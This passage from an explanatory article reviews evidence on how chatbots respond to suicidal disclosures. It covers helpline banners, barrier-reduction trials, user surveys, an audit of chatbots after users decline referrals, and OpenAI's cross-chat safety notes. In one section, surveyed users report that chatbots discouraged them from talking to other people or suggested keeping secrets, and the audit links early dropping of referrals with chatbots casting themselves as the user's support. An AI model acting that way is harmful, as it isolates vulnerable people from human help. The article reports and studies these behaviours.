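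In the Australian results, people whose searches openly expressed suicidal thoughts clicked on 3.5% of the ads they saw, compared with 5.1% for people searching about troubles such as debt or loneliness. Once on the site, they engaged more often, 31% of the time compared with 22%, so about 1.1% of ad displays in each group ended in engagement. The pattern is tentative because the high-risk group made only 118 clicks. If it holds, the difficulty with people in the most danger is getting them to open the resource.

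Some people may overlook the notice. Onie and colleagues point to eye-tracking research on "banner blindness", the tendency to ignore anything that looks like a banner. However, Cheng and Yom-Tov cite an earlier study in which a helpline notice did attract attention because of its prominent position. Onie and colleagues also mention reports that search banners raised calls to the American hotline by 10% in certain instances. Call increases are more useful to a designer than click rates, but without the details behind those reports it is hard to say how much of the increase the banners caused.

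### Between the click and the counsellor

A person who taps a link may still have to complete other steps before reaching anyone. On the Quebec site, users who asked for a chat first had to answer screening questions, which let counsellors see the most urgent cases sooner. Côté and Lane counted 6,300 people who answered the first question. Of these, 5,825 reached the last one, even though the questions in between asked about suicidal thoughts and plans. Only 2,711 people answered the last question, which asked for a first name or an alias.

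In this study, only 4% of users left during a five-question scale about suicidal thoughts, although staff at online crisis services sometimes worry that direct questions about suicide will drive people away. More than half of those who were asked for a name, which could be invented, left at that point. Côté and Lane suggest that the name question made people feel less anonymous. The study was not an experiment, and the question's position at the end may have contributed to the loss, but the loss is large enough that removing the question is an obvious thing to try.

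Over a year, the service received 6,152 requests for a conversation, and a quarter of them led to no intervention. Where counsellors recorded a reason, the most common was that the user didn't respond when the chat began. These users may have changed their minds while waiting, found help elsewhere or lost their connection.

A chatbot company that logs taps on its banner would count all these people as successes. The helpline could tell the company how many visitors from the banner reached a counsellor, without revealing who they were. The company could also shorten the route, as Gemini's one-touch panel does, which gives people fewer points at which to give up than a link to a website with a form.

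### Answering the reason for reluctance

Some people see a crisis line's number and know what it is for, but don't want to use it. With a barrier reduction message, they are asked why and then shown a response to the reason they give. Researchers have tested these messages in randomised trials, which can show whether the messages themselves had an effect.

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock ran the trial reported in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019) on Koko, which Morris co-founded. At the time, Koko was an app where people helped one another reframe stressful situations. During six weeks in 2017, software and human moderators flagged posts by 1,580 users as possible crises, mostly involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury. This step missed some people, since the software caught only 64% of the crisis posts in a labelled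 set.

Every flagged user received a list of crisis services. The app then asked half of them how likely they were to use the list, and only 21.8% said "very likely". The others saw a menu of common worries and could tap one to read a reply of two or three sentences. More than half chose "I just want to chat", and 43% said they did not want the police called. Anyone worried about the police could read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

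Five hours later, the app asked whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the group offered the message said yes, compared with 39.8% of the group that got only the list. Most people didn't reply, and if they are all counted as not having used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23 in the message group. The benefit may be real, but the evidence for it is self-reported. "Tried" could mean a long conversation with a counsellor or a glance at a website, and people who had discussed their reluctance with the app may have felt more pressure to say yes.

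About a third of the flagged users in the trial said they were not in crisis themselves. Roughly half of these said the software had misread them, and the rest had been writing about someone else. Yet 41% of those who said they were misread and who answered the follow-up reported having used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some had been in crisis and had denied it. If a chatbot took its banner down as soon as Mara typed "I'm fine", it might therefore remove something she would have used later.

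*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger difference in another Koko trial, this one with social media users whom platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis. Some received the 988 hotline number, and others received a one-minute interactive response. In the interactive group, 78% reported using the resources they were given, compared with 39% of those who received the number. The interactive group's hopelessness also fell somewhat more over the next ten minutes. But the usage figures cover whatever resources each group received, so they do not show that twice as many people spoke to a counsellor.

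The Dutch helpline 113 tested a similar idea on its own website and got a different result. About 3,800 people a month complete its anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. Some 70% of them score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the helpline's contact page. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited people with severe scores, leaving out those who already said they were very likely to make contact. They asked everyone why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a reply addressing the reason they chose, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The other half read the site's usual advice.

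At the end, each person could press a button marked "exit" or one marked "helpline". In the tailored group 33.1% pressed "helpline", compared with 35.7% in the comparison group, a difference well within chance. But the tailored group rated themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later, by about a fifth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether they did.

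| Trial | People in the trial | What the comparison group received | What the researchers counted | Message group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | App users flagged as possibly in crisis | List of crisis services | Said hours later that they had tried one | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Social media users flagged as possibly in crisis | 988 hotline number | Said they had used the resources given | 78.0% | 38.6% |
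| Van der Burgt and colleagues | Self-test users with severe suicidal thoughts | Question about reluctance, then usual advice | Pressed the helpline button at the end | 33.1% | 35.7% |

The Dutch researchers recorded an action as it happened, while both Koko trials relied on what people said they had done. Counting immediate clicks would miss someone who closed the page and rang the next day, and the rise in stated willingness is consistent with some people doing that. Stated willingness was linked to later reported use in the first Koko trial, where 69% of those who had said "very likely" reported using a service, compared with 43% of the others.

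The participants also differed. Koko's users were young, with an average age of about 18 in a separate survey, and their crises included eating disorders and abuse. The Dutch participants all had severe suicidal thoughts and had already found the helpline's website, so anyone who needed only a little reassurance to contact the helpline may have done so before the trial began. More than a third of those assigned to a group dropped out, and they might have responded differently.

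The comparison groups may explain more of the gap. In the first Koko trial, only the message group had to think about whether it would use the services, whereas in the Dutch trial both groups had to say what was holding them back. If being asked is what helps, both Dutch groups got that help, and the trial tested only the text that followed. This explanation fits a finding from Koko that neither the worry a person chose to read about nor the number they opened predicted whether they used a service.

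Chance may also explain some of the difference between the two results. Koko's result is compatible with a relative increase in use of anywhere from 3% to 46%, and the Dutch finding is also consistent with an increase near the bottom of that range.

About a third of each group in the Dutch trial pressed the helpline button, although fewer than a tenth of ordinary self-test users open the contact page. The researchers did not set out to test this difference. The trial's participants were volunteers who had stayed to the end, which would raise the figure. The final screen may also have raised it, because it offered only two choices, one of which was the helpline. A chatbot could offer the same simple choice without knowing why someone was reluctant.

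None of these trials measured what a second prompt adds. Mara saw a helpline number twenty minutes before she opened her new chat. Seeing it again might help if she had meant to ring and lost her nerve, but if she ignored it because she was afraid to talk, the same number would not address that fear.

### What people who use chatbots report

Evidence from search users and app users can only suggest what chatbot users would do. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, from a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support in the past year. Just over half had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves that year, and 71% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. The results concern chatbots in general, not the start of a new chat.

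Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of participants at least once. The paper reports that 97.9% of these participants approved, but that figure excludes those who answered that it depends on the situation. With them included, 80% said a chatbot should make such suggestions, 18% said it depends and fewer than 2% said it should not. This is still strong support, and stronger than complaints on forums would suggest.

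The researchers did not detect a link between how often chatbots suggested professional help and whether people said they had contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; plausible range 0.66 to 1.86). They also detected no link with contacting a trusted person or delaying action on suicidal urges. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer, however, were associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00; plausible range 1.34 to 3.49). These suggestions were also more strongly related to contacting a professional than suggestions of professional help were.

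The survey can't support the conclusion that chatbots should recommend friends instead of helplines. A chatbot is more likely to suggest crisis support to someone who sounds desperate, and a desperate person may find it harder to contact anyone, so a referral that helped could appear useless. The range of 0.66 to 1.86 is compatible with a worthwhile benefit and also with some harm. Nearly everyone had received a suggestion to seek crisis support, so the researchers had few people without one for comparison.

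The result for friends could mislead in the opposite direction. A chatbot is more likely to say "could you call your sister?" to someone who has mentioned a sister they get on with, and that person was already more likely to call her. People who did call may also remember the suggestion better. Respondents were recalling a whole year, and the survey didn't establish whether the suggestion came before the call. Varadarajan and colleagues do point out that the questions about friends and about professionals appeared together and used the same answer scales, so question format is unlikely to explain the difference.

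Participants' reasons for turning to AI make the pattern plausible. The most common, chosen by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Cost was chosen by 31%, and 28% had not thought their problem serious enough for professional help, which was also the most common reason for reluctance in the Dutch trial. A hotline number doesn't address the fear of burdening someone or the belief that the problem isn't serious enough. Most participants were already receiving care, so they already knew that professional help exists. Already being in therapy was the strongest predictor of contacting a professional.

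Users who worry about being a burden may need practical help to contact a friend, not just the suggestion. Varadarajan and colleagues propose that a chatbot help the user think of someone safe, draft a short message or ask when that person is free. The chatbot would first need to ask whether the user has someone like that. Forty per cent of participants said they used AI partly because they had nobody they trusted to talk to. About one in six said AI was their only source of mental health support, and 70% of those people had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. A helpline may be the only human contact a chatbot can offer them at night.

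Other chatbot behaviour can also work against a referral. Fourteen per cent of participants said a chatbot had discouraged them from talking to other people or had suggested keeping something secret. 81% had received generic or repetitive answers, and those who received more of them also reported worse outcomes. One participant complained that the chatbot didn't continue from their last conversation and repeated its earlier answers. Another felt worse when ChatGPT forgot what they had told it. Both describe something like starting over in a new chat. To someone in Mara's position, an identical helpline message in a second chat could seem like another generic answer that ignored what they had said.

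The researchers also asked what a chatbot should do when someone says they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. Participants ranked six responses:

- show standard crisis resources immediately;
- acknowledge what the person said, then show the resources;
- ask a few questions about safety and context, then give more tailored resources or next steps;
- ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay in the conversation while offering options;
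- carry on talking, and give resources only if the person asks or immediate danger becomes clear;
- connect the person to a human immediately.

The highest-ranked response overall was to acknowledge the person and then show resources, ahead of showing resources immediately, though the two differ by perhaps a sentence. People were most visibly divided over immediate connection to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

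Varadarajan and colleagues then compared people at different levels of risk. They scored each participant by the difference in average rank between responses that give standard resources or hand the person over and responses that keep talking or tailor the help. Scores can range from +3, for someone who ranks every resource or handover option above all the others, to −3 for the reverse. The average was +1.30 for participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 for those with such thoughts, and +0.07 for those with at least two markers of risk.

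So the people most likely to receive a crisis prompt were the least keen on it, although a score near zero means they had no clear preference on average, not that they rejected helplines. Some may have called one before and been disappointed. Others may fear what would happen if they called, since 21% of the whole sample had used AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional.

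Participants' preferences don't establish which response is safest. They were ranking replies to an imagined person, and someone in danger may dislike the response that keeps them alive. But a response only helps if the person stays long enough to receive it, and about a quarter of participants ranked an immediate transfer to a stranger as the worst of the six responses. A chatbot could offer a one-tap connection to a person and keep talking while Mara decides whether to use it.

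## How the message is worded and what happens when the user declines

Suppose the chatbot had answered Mara's disclosure in the first chat like this: "I'm sorry tonight is so hard. You said you've been thinking about killing yourself, so I want you to have this number. You can call or text 988 at any hour. Are you safe right now? If you'd rather not call, what puts you off? We can keep talking either way."

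In the message, the chatbot acknowledges what the user said, explains why it is showing a phone number, names a resource, asks about her safety and what might stop her from using the resource, and offers to continue the conversation. A designer can leave out any of these parts, and that choice may matter most to someone who isn't ready to call.

### The parts of a crisis message

An acknowledgement shows Mara that the reply is about her and is not a standard notice. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gave their top ranking to acknowledgement followed by resources. But when they rated seven qualities they wanted in a chatbot's emotional support, honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first and emotional warmth came last. Warmth still averaged 3.99 out of 5, so it matters to users, but one plain sentence of acknowledgement may be enough.

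Explaining why a crisis number appears matters more in a new chat than in the first one. Mara can work out why a number appeared just after she wrote about suicide, but if it appears above a question about a dog, she may wonder what information the company has kept about her. When a chatbot has to decline a subject, Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, suggest telling users that the limit comes from the chatbot's design and not from anything they did. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues liked a similar message from the companion app Replika, which apologised that it was still learning to talk about the topic. That message is kinder than a rebuke, but it misleads people if the company has decided that the chatbot should never discuss the topic.

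If the message names a resource, Mara doesn't have to find one herself, as she would if it only advised her to "talk to someone." A clinician in the same study suggested naming two, such as 988 and Crisis Text Line, and asking which one the person would be more likely to use. This gives the person a small decision to make and reminds them that they have a choice.

The question about safety helps the chatbot judge whether to suggest a helpline, emergency services or something less urgent. The question about barriers can reveal why someone is reluctant. Barrier reduction messages are meant to address that reason, though they have had mixed results in trials so far. One of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants feared that nobody would look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if a hospital admitted her. A phone number can't help with that, but a chatbot that had asked about barriers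 could help her work out who might look after him.

Offering to keep talking when giving a crisis number shows the user that the chatbot isn't ending the conversation, but it may also give them less reason to contact anyone else. In the survey, people whose chatbots more often encouraged them to keep talking also reported relying on AI more. The correlation was weak (0.24), and people who already relied on a chatbot may have had more such conversations. The chatbot can reduce the risk by tying its offer to human contact. Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. In Whiteside's sample wording for an acute crisis, the chatbot offers to connect the person to 988 and to share calming steps while they are on the line.

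Several of these parts also appear in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a safety test that clinicians helped to design. One language model plays users at different levels of suicide risk, and another judges the chatbot's replies. The judge checks whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks questions to confirm it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and is open about the limits of AI. None of these five criteria addresses what stops a person from accepting help. The test also does not cover banners and pop-ups, judges each conversation separately, and measures safety, not effectiveness.

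The six parts would not all fit in a banner, and someone in crisis may struggle with two questions at once. The banner could give the resource and the reason for offering it, and the model could then acknowledge what the person said and ask about safety in its reply. It can ask about barriers later, if the person hesitates or says no.

### Three openings for a new chat

The three openings below are invented and untested. Each would appear in Mara's second chat before the chatbot answered her question about the dog.

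The first gives only a phone number: "If you are in crisis, call or text 988." It suits Mara only if she considers herself in crisis, is willing to contact a stranger, and lives in the United States. It needs no record of the earlier chat and, like a permanent help button, reveals nothing to an onlooker if every user sees it. But it doesn't address whatever stopped Mara from calling the same number twenty minutes ago.

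The second message acknowledges that the user may be struggling and offers a choice: "If tonight is a hard one, we can talk about it here, or I can help you reach someone. Or we can go straight to your question." This needs no record either, and the last sentence lets Mara move on without denying anything. But it relies on people in distress recognising themselves in a vague description. Some may not, and others may take the vagueness to mean the chatbot would rather not hear about suicide. Users would also soon learn to skip the message, as they do with any message that everyone sees. Mara might choose "talk about it here" every time because it is easiest, and never reach a person.

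The third opening refers to the earlier chat: "Earlier tonight you told me you'd been thinking about suicide. How are things now? I can help with the dog as well." Mara can see why she got the message, and she doesn't have to start again. It assumes that the product kept an accurate record, that Mara hasn't lent the phone to someone else, and that she doesn't mind the chatbot bringing the subject up. If she opened a new chat to get away from the subject, she may conclude that anything she admits will come up in later chats, and say less next time.

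Softening the third message to "you were having a rough time earlier" would reveal less but make the reason less clear. The explicit version is easiest to justify when the disclosure was recent and unmistakable. When the record is old or uncertain, the second opening does less harm if the record is wrong.

### How users and clinicians see being redirected

Tang and colleagues studied how people experience refusals when they seek mental health support from a chatbot. They count it as a refusal when the chatbot says no outright or steers the conversation elsewhere. A chatbot can give a crisis line's number and keep talking, so a crisis message isn't necessarily a refusal. But many refusals in the study ended with advice to seek help somewhere else, and users often reacted to the refusal and the advice together.

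The researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States (32 users and 21 mental health professionals) and then interviewed 16 of them. The evidence concerns chatbots in general, and most of the interview examples did not involve a suicidal disclosure.

The users described a break in a relationship. U2 became angry and sad when ChatGPT would no longer talk to him and felt he was "losing a friend." U1 felt shame when a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate. She found gentler redirections harder to recognise because they came inside paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. She came to prefer blunt refusals because she could at least tell what had happened. Her experience suggests that hiding a referral inside friendly text may work once or twice but then make a regular user distrust the friendly text as well.

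Generic referrals annoyed people who already knew about the resource or had reasons to avoid it. U5 felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor because he already knew he could call one. U1 did not want to call 988 because the service had once checked her location, and she worried that a call could bring the police to her home. A chatbot could tell her how rarely helplines send emergency services, as the app in the first Koko trial did, but this wouldn't undo her earlier experience.

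U2 was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but he later thought it had been right and wished he had listened earlier. He also called himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. His initial reaction was therefore a poor guide to whether the advice was right, but his later approval may have depended on having help nearby. The same advice could leave someone without transport or insurance with no practical next step.

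The survey results show a similar difference between short-term and longer-term effects. Participants rated examples of refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the effect in the first minutes or hours and 4.07 for the effect over days or longer. Professionals rated refusals slightly higher than users did (4.07 against 3.64). These averages are all close to the middle of the scale, and participants were judging short descriptions of other people's experiences, mostly taken from online complaints.

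The professionals generally still favoured referral. MHP6 argued that nobody can know how a person in crisis will interpret what a chatbot writes, so the safest course is to defer to human care. But MHP1 said that a crisis number on its own can feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them," and MHP2 thought that someone who already felt hopeless might decide that even the AI didn't want to help. People who provide human care for a living could be expected to prefer it, but they have also seen referrals go badly.

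MHP6 said that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, the client often gets upset and says they won't tell her anything next time. She can then try to rebuild trust over later sessions. If a chatbot offends Mara by giving her a hotline number, it can't try to rebuild her trust once she opens a new chat, unless the new chat has some record that the first one went badly.

### When the user says no

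*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with a suicidal statement, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot made a referral, the script declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." It stopped declining once a reply contained no referral, or after ten attempts. A referral was any suggestion to contact a person or service outside the chat, or to be near another person, including a passing mention of a helpline.

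Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific resource, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. The chatbots differed mainly in what they did after the user declined. The average number of refusals after which a chatbot still repeated the referral ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5, which almost always stopped after the first refusal, to 9.94 out of a possible ten for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped referring after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

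The number of repeated referrals doesn't measure how closely a chatbot attends to the person's safety. The table shows five of the 17 chatbots. The first and last columns of figures are percentages of conversations, and the middle two are percentages of replies.

| Chatbot | Still referring after the user declined ten times | Asked about safety after the user declined | Offered to continue after the user declined | Referred again after a change of subject |
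|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98.4% | 100% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 83.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help, in different words each time, but almost never asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending help but asked about safety in every reply. A company could call either behaviour responsible. Nepal and colleagues also found that chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). This combination is worrying if it leads people to rely on the chatbot instead of a person, but the audit had no real users, so it could not observe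 whether that happens.

The chatbots rarely asked why a user declined help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help after the user declined, 173 (2.0%) asked about barriers. The most persistent chatbots wrote the largest share of the 8,818 replies, and Gemini 3.7 Flash alone wrote about a sixth. Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 asked about barriers most often, in 12.2% of its replies after a refusal. The count excludes replies that guessed at a barrier and addressed it, for example by saying that a helpline is free and confidential. This can help if the guess is right, but telling someone that the call is free doesn't help if they are worried about the police.

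How long a chatbot kept referring a user who declined depended more on which chatbot it was than on how much danger the user was in. On average, chatbots kept referring through 4.27 refusals when the user had announced an intention to die, compared with 3.01 when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped after fewer refusals, about half as many in OpenAI's two pairs. The audit did not test whether repeating a referral helps, so it does not show whether the newer versions are less safe.

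Also unlike a person such as Mara, the scripted user never softened or asked a question, and in its second refusal it said the chatbot was the only one it could talk to. The researchers reached the models through a developer connection, without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps. Someone who says no in the Gemini app might still see Google's help panel, and a Claude user might still see a banner. A model that drops the subject may do less harm if the app keeps the crisis line number visible.

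### Changing the subject is not opening a new chat

In the last part of each conversation, the scripted user asked to talk about something else and moved on to medieval history. The models still made another referral in 53.6% of conversations. They did so more often after a stated intention to die (68.4%) than after a passive wish to be dead (40.0%). Claude Opus 5.5 made another referral in 76% of its conversations, although it had almost always stopped referring when the user first said no.

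The audit's question about castles, asked after a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, resembles Mara's question about her dog, but the audit didn't reset the conversation before asking it. The script sent the chatbot the whole conversation with every message, including the disclosure and each refusal, so the test measured whether a model acts on a disclosure that is still in its input. After a reset without memory, the model would receive only the question about castles, and nothing in that question would prompt it to mention a helpline.

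DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never returned to the subject, even when the disclosure was in the conversation, so giving a model a note about earlier risk does not guarantee that it will use the note. Researchers could adapt the audit to study resets by sending the history questions after the full earlier conversation, with a short note in place of that conversation, and on their own.

All 2,550 conversations began as new sessions with no memory, so their openings provide some evidence about fresh chats. If Mara opened a new chat and wrote again that she wanted to die, she would almost certainly receive another referral. The chatbot would have no record of her earlier disclosure or refusal. With a chatbot that stops offering the number after one refusal, she would get the number, decline it, talk for a while, start a new chat and get it again. This could be a useful second chance or repetition that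 makes people stop reading.

### Whether to ask again

All 17 chatbots gave the response that California's SB 243 requires from companion chatbots when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. They differed widely in what they did next, and the law does not specify what a chatbot should do when someone declines. Tang and colleagues also worry that such laws encourage standard messages.

Kaveladze and colleagues make the fullest case against referrals driven by liability, but they still want chatbots to refer people. In the community-helper approach described earlier, the chatbot would ask directly about risk and might help the person practise a call to a crisis line. It would also recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects.

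Ni and Yang warn of what they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm," the distress caused when a safety rule suddenly cuts off an emotional conversation. They compare it to a therapist ending treatment without warning. Their proposed remedy starts with validation, then gives an explanation and a choice of options, and ends with a plan. The comparison is plausible, but they rely on theories of psychotherapy and on users' reports, including an anonymous social media post, and they present the remedy as a hypothesis that still needs testing. A referral can also interrupt help that is already under way. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) found that models inserted crisis resources inappropriately into simulated therapy exercises.

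*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides striking evidence against relying on referrals. The study surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 mental health experts, the same sample sizes as in Tang and colleagues' separate study. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One respondent, R52, grew frustrated at being told repeatedly to call and eventually went to sleep.

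The survey can't show that referrals fail, even though none of the 53 respondents called a helpline. In the American search-ad campaign described earlier, about 0.6% of ad displays led to a call. At that rate, a group of 53 people would include no callers nearly three times in four. Only four of the respondents had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal, and the researchers don't report how many received a helpline referral. The survey does suggest that helplines are not the usual way chatbot users reach another person, since 20% of respondents sought professional care after the conversation and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer.

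Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should first prepare people to accept help. Their experts suggested asking whether the person has somewhere or someone to go to the next day, or naming people in their life who might be supportive. These questions are easier to answer at one in the morning than a request to call a stranger right away, and the answers could lead to a call later. But the survey had no comparison group, and most respondents were satisfied with their chatbot, so nobody knows whether such questions would have led more of them to contact someone.

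The case for repeating a referral is based on how people think in a crisis. Whiteside told Frances that suicidal thinking works like tunnel vision, making it hard to remember past resilience or see a way out, and that the feeling often eases within hours or days. On this view, Mara might refuse a referral at one o'clock but accept one at twenty past. Whiteside wants chatbots to become more directive as distress rises and to say every time, "I'm a machine. Real human connection matters."

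Other research on seeking help partly supports this. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Chatbots that accept the first refusal may therefore stop referring the people in most danger. Suicide prevention courses teach teachers and other laypeople to persuade a reluctant person to accept help, which includes understanding what is stopping them. A chatbot that only gives ten versions of the same recommendation doesn't try to understand this.

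Both camps think a chatbot should not give a crisis line number and then stop talking, and both would have it push for urgent help when someone may be in immediate danger. They differ more over a person who is distressed but not in immediate danger and has already declined help. Whiteside would have the chatbot repeat that human contact matters, while Kaveladze and colleagues would have it look for a smaller step.

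Neither side has shown that its approach leads more people to contact someone or fewer to attempt suicide. The trials of barrier reduction messages come closest, but they tested an answer to people's reluctance, not what to do after someone has declined several times. A direct test would randomly assign people who decline a referral to one of three responses: the referral again, a question about what makes contacting someone hard, or continued conversation with the number still on the screen. The researchers would need to find out some days later whether each person had contacted anyone and how they were doing. They would also need a clear rule for overriding the assigned response when someone was in immediate danger.

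For now, when a user first declines to call a crisis line, it is reasonable for the chatbot to ask once what is stopping them and keep the number visible. The question takes one sentence and may reveal a problem the chatbot can help with. To do the same after a reset, the chatbot would need a note that Mara had declined as well as that she had been at risk. It could then ask what had put her off calling, instead of giving her the number as if for the first time.

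## Safety notes that a system carries into the next chat

OpenAI's safety summaries for ChatGPT, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, come close to this. OpenAI hasn't said whether a summary would record that Mara declined a helpline, but it has described the process in enough detail to trace through her two chats.

### From the first chat to the second

Mara's statement that she has been thinking about killing herself raises a serious safety concern, so a separate model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about what she said. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time. When she opens a new chat and asks about the dog, ChatGPT can use the note if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to such notes, so it might try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer.

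Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to write a summary, how much of the earlier conversation matters and how long the model should consider it. The company has not published the resulting rules.

Deciding whether a note is relevant is probably the hardest step. If the system judged relevance only from Mara's question about the dog, it would leave the note out in the kind of case the note is meant for. The system has to consider the question and the note together, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it does this.

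A simple filter would do badly here, judging by the *PersistBench* experiments (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) on ordinary memories, such as a user's job or beliefs. Some test cases were designed to elicit the use of irrelevant memories, and others required a memory. Without a filter, irrelevant memories distorted the models' answers in 50% of the first group on average, and the models failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 20% of the second. The researchers then passed on only memories similar in meaning to the user's question. At a strict setting, the distortions disappeared, but the models failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of cases. Having a second model choose the memories was a better compromise, with answers distorted in 31% of cases and helpful memories not fully used in 27%.

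A similarity filter strict enough to keep a note about suicide out of a chat about recipes would probably also keep it out of Mara's second chat, because a question about rehoming a dog has little in common with the note on the surface.

### What a user can find out about the note

OpenAI's help pages from October 2026 describe in detail how users can manage ordinary memory, but they offer no similar controls for safety summaries.

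| Question | Ordinary memory in ChatGPT | Safety summary |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | A saved memory stays until the user deletes it, and logs of it may remain for 30 days more | A "limited time", with no figure |
| Can the user read it? | Yes, though the overview may leave out details | No way described |
| Can the user correct or delete it? | Yes | No way described |
| Does turning off memory stop its use? | Yes | No |
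| Can an unpersonalised temporary chat use it? | No | Yes, in rare, high-risk situations |

If the summary recorded that Mara was planning to die when she had said only that she was thinking about it, she might never find out. ChatGPT can list the sources it used to personalise a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the reply, and does not say whether it would include a safety summary. Mara could tell ChatGPT that it had misunderstood her, but that might improve the conversation without changing the summary.

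OpenAI doesn't say whether deleting a chat also deletes the safety note drawn from it. Keeping the note may be justified, since someone in danger might delete a chat to hide it. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI can't publish how long it keeps these notes. Whether users should have a say in what a note contains is a separate question.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI tested the update on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. For GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others when the risk was spread over several chats. OpenAI did not publish the scores from before or after the update, either for these figures or for its 50% figure for long single chats.

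Suppose the earlier version responded safely in 40% of the suicide tests. A 39% improvement could mean that the score rose by 39% of its old value, to 55.6%, or by 39 percentage points, to 79%. In 1,000 test conversations, unsafe responses would fall from 600 to 444 in the first case and to 210 in the second.

| Invented starting score | If it rose by 39% of that score | If it rose by 39 percentage points |
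|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.8% | 59% |
| 40% | 55.6% | 79% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 99% |

A score can't exceed 100%, so the real starting score must have been below about 72% on the first reading and no higher than 61% on the second. Either way, the earlier version gave an unsafe response in more than a quarter of these tests. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so this doesn't mean ChatGPT failed that often in ordinary use.

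The 39% also can't be attributed to the notes alone, because OpenAI introduced them in a set of updates that included training ChatGPT to handle risky context better. Comparing the same trained model with and without the notes would show what they add.

In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average would be the same if about two-thirds of the notes had a small flaw (a score of 4) or if about one in six were badly wrong (a score of 1), with the rest scoring 5. The first is more likely, but OpenAI doesn't say how the scores were spread or what counted as a small flaw. In a note this short, one wrong detail could change the meaning, for instance if the note said Mara had suicidal thoughts when she was describing her sister's, or treated a night ten years ago as recent.

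OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with the safety context and responses without it in everyday chats. This is reassuring for most people, but it is weak evidence about the few who have an inaccurate note, because the average for everyday conversations would hardly move even if ChatGPT treated those few much worse.

OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including serious cases where the danger comes from the wider context and not from an explicit request. Answering Mara's question takes that kind of judgement, but the claim covers context in general, not notes carried over from an earlier chat.

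### Notes that are wrong or out of date

If ChatGPT misunderstands Mara in her first chat, she can correct it, and it then has both her original words and the correction. In the second chat, ChatGPT has only the note. An error in the note is therefore harder to catch than the same error in the first chat.

False alarms could also become notes. If every flag from the invented detector described earlier produced a note, most notes would be about people who weren't at risk. OpenAI reserves summaries for rare, high-risk situations, which should reduce the number of mistaken notes. But a stricter threshold will also leave some people in danger without one.

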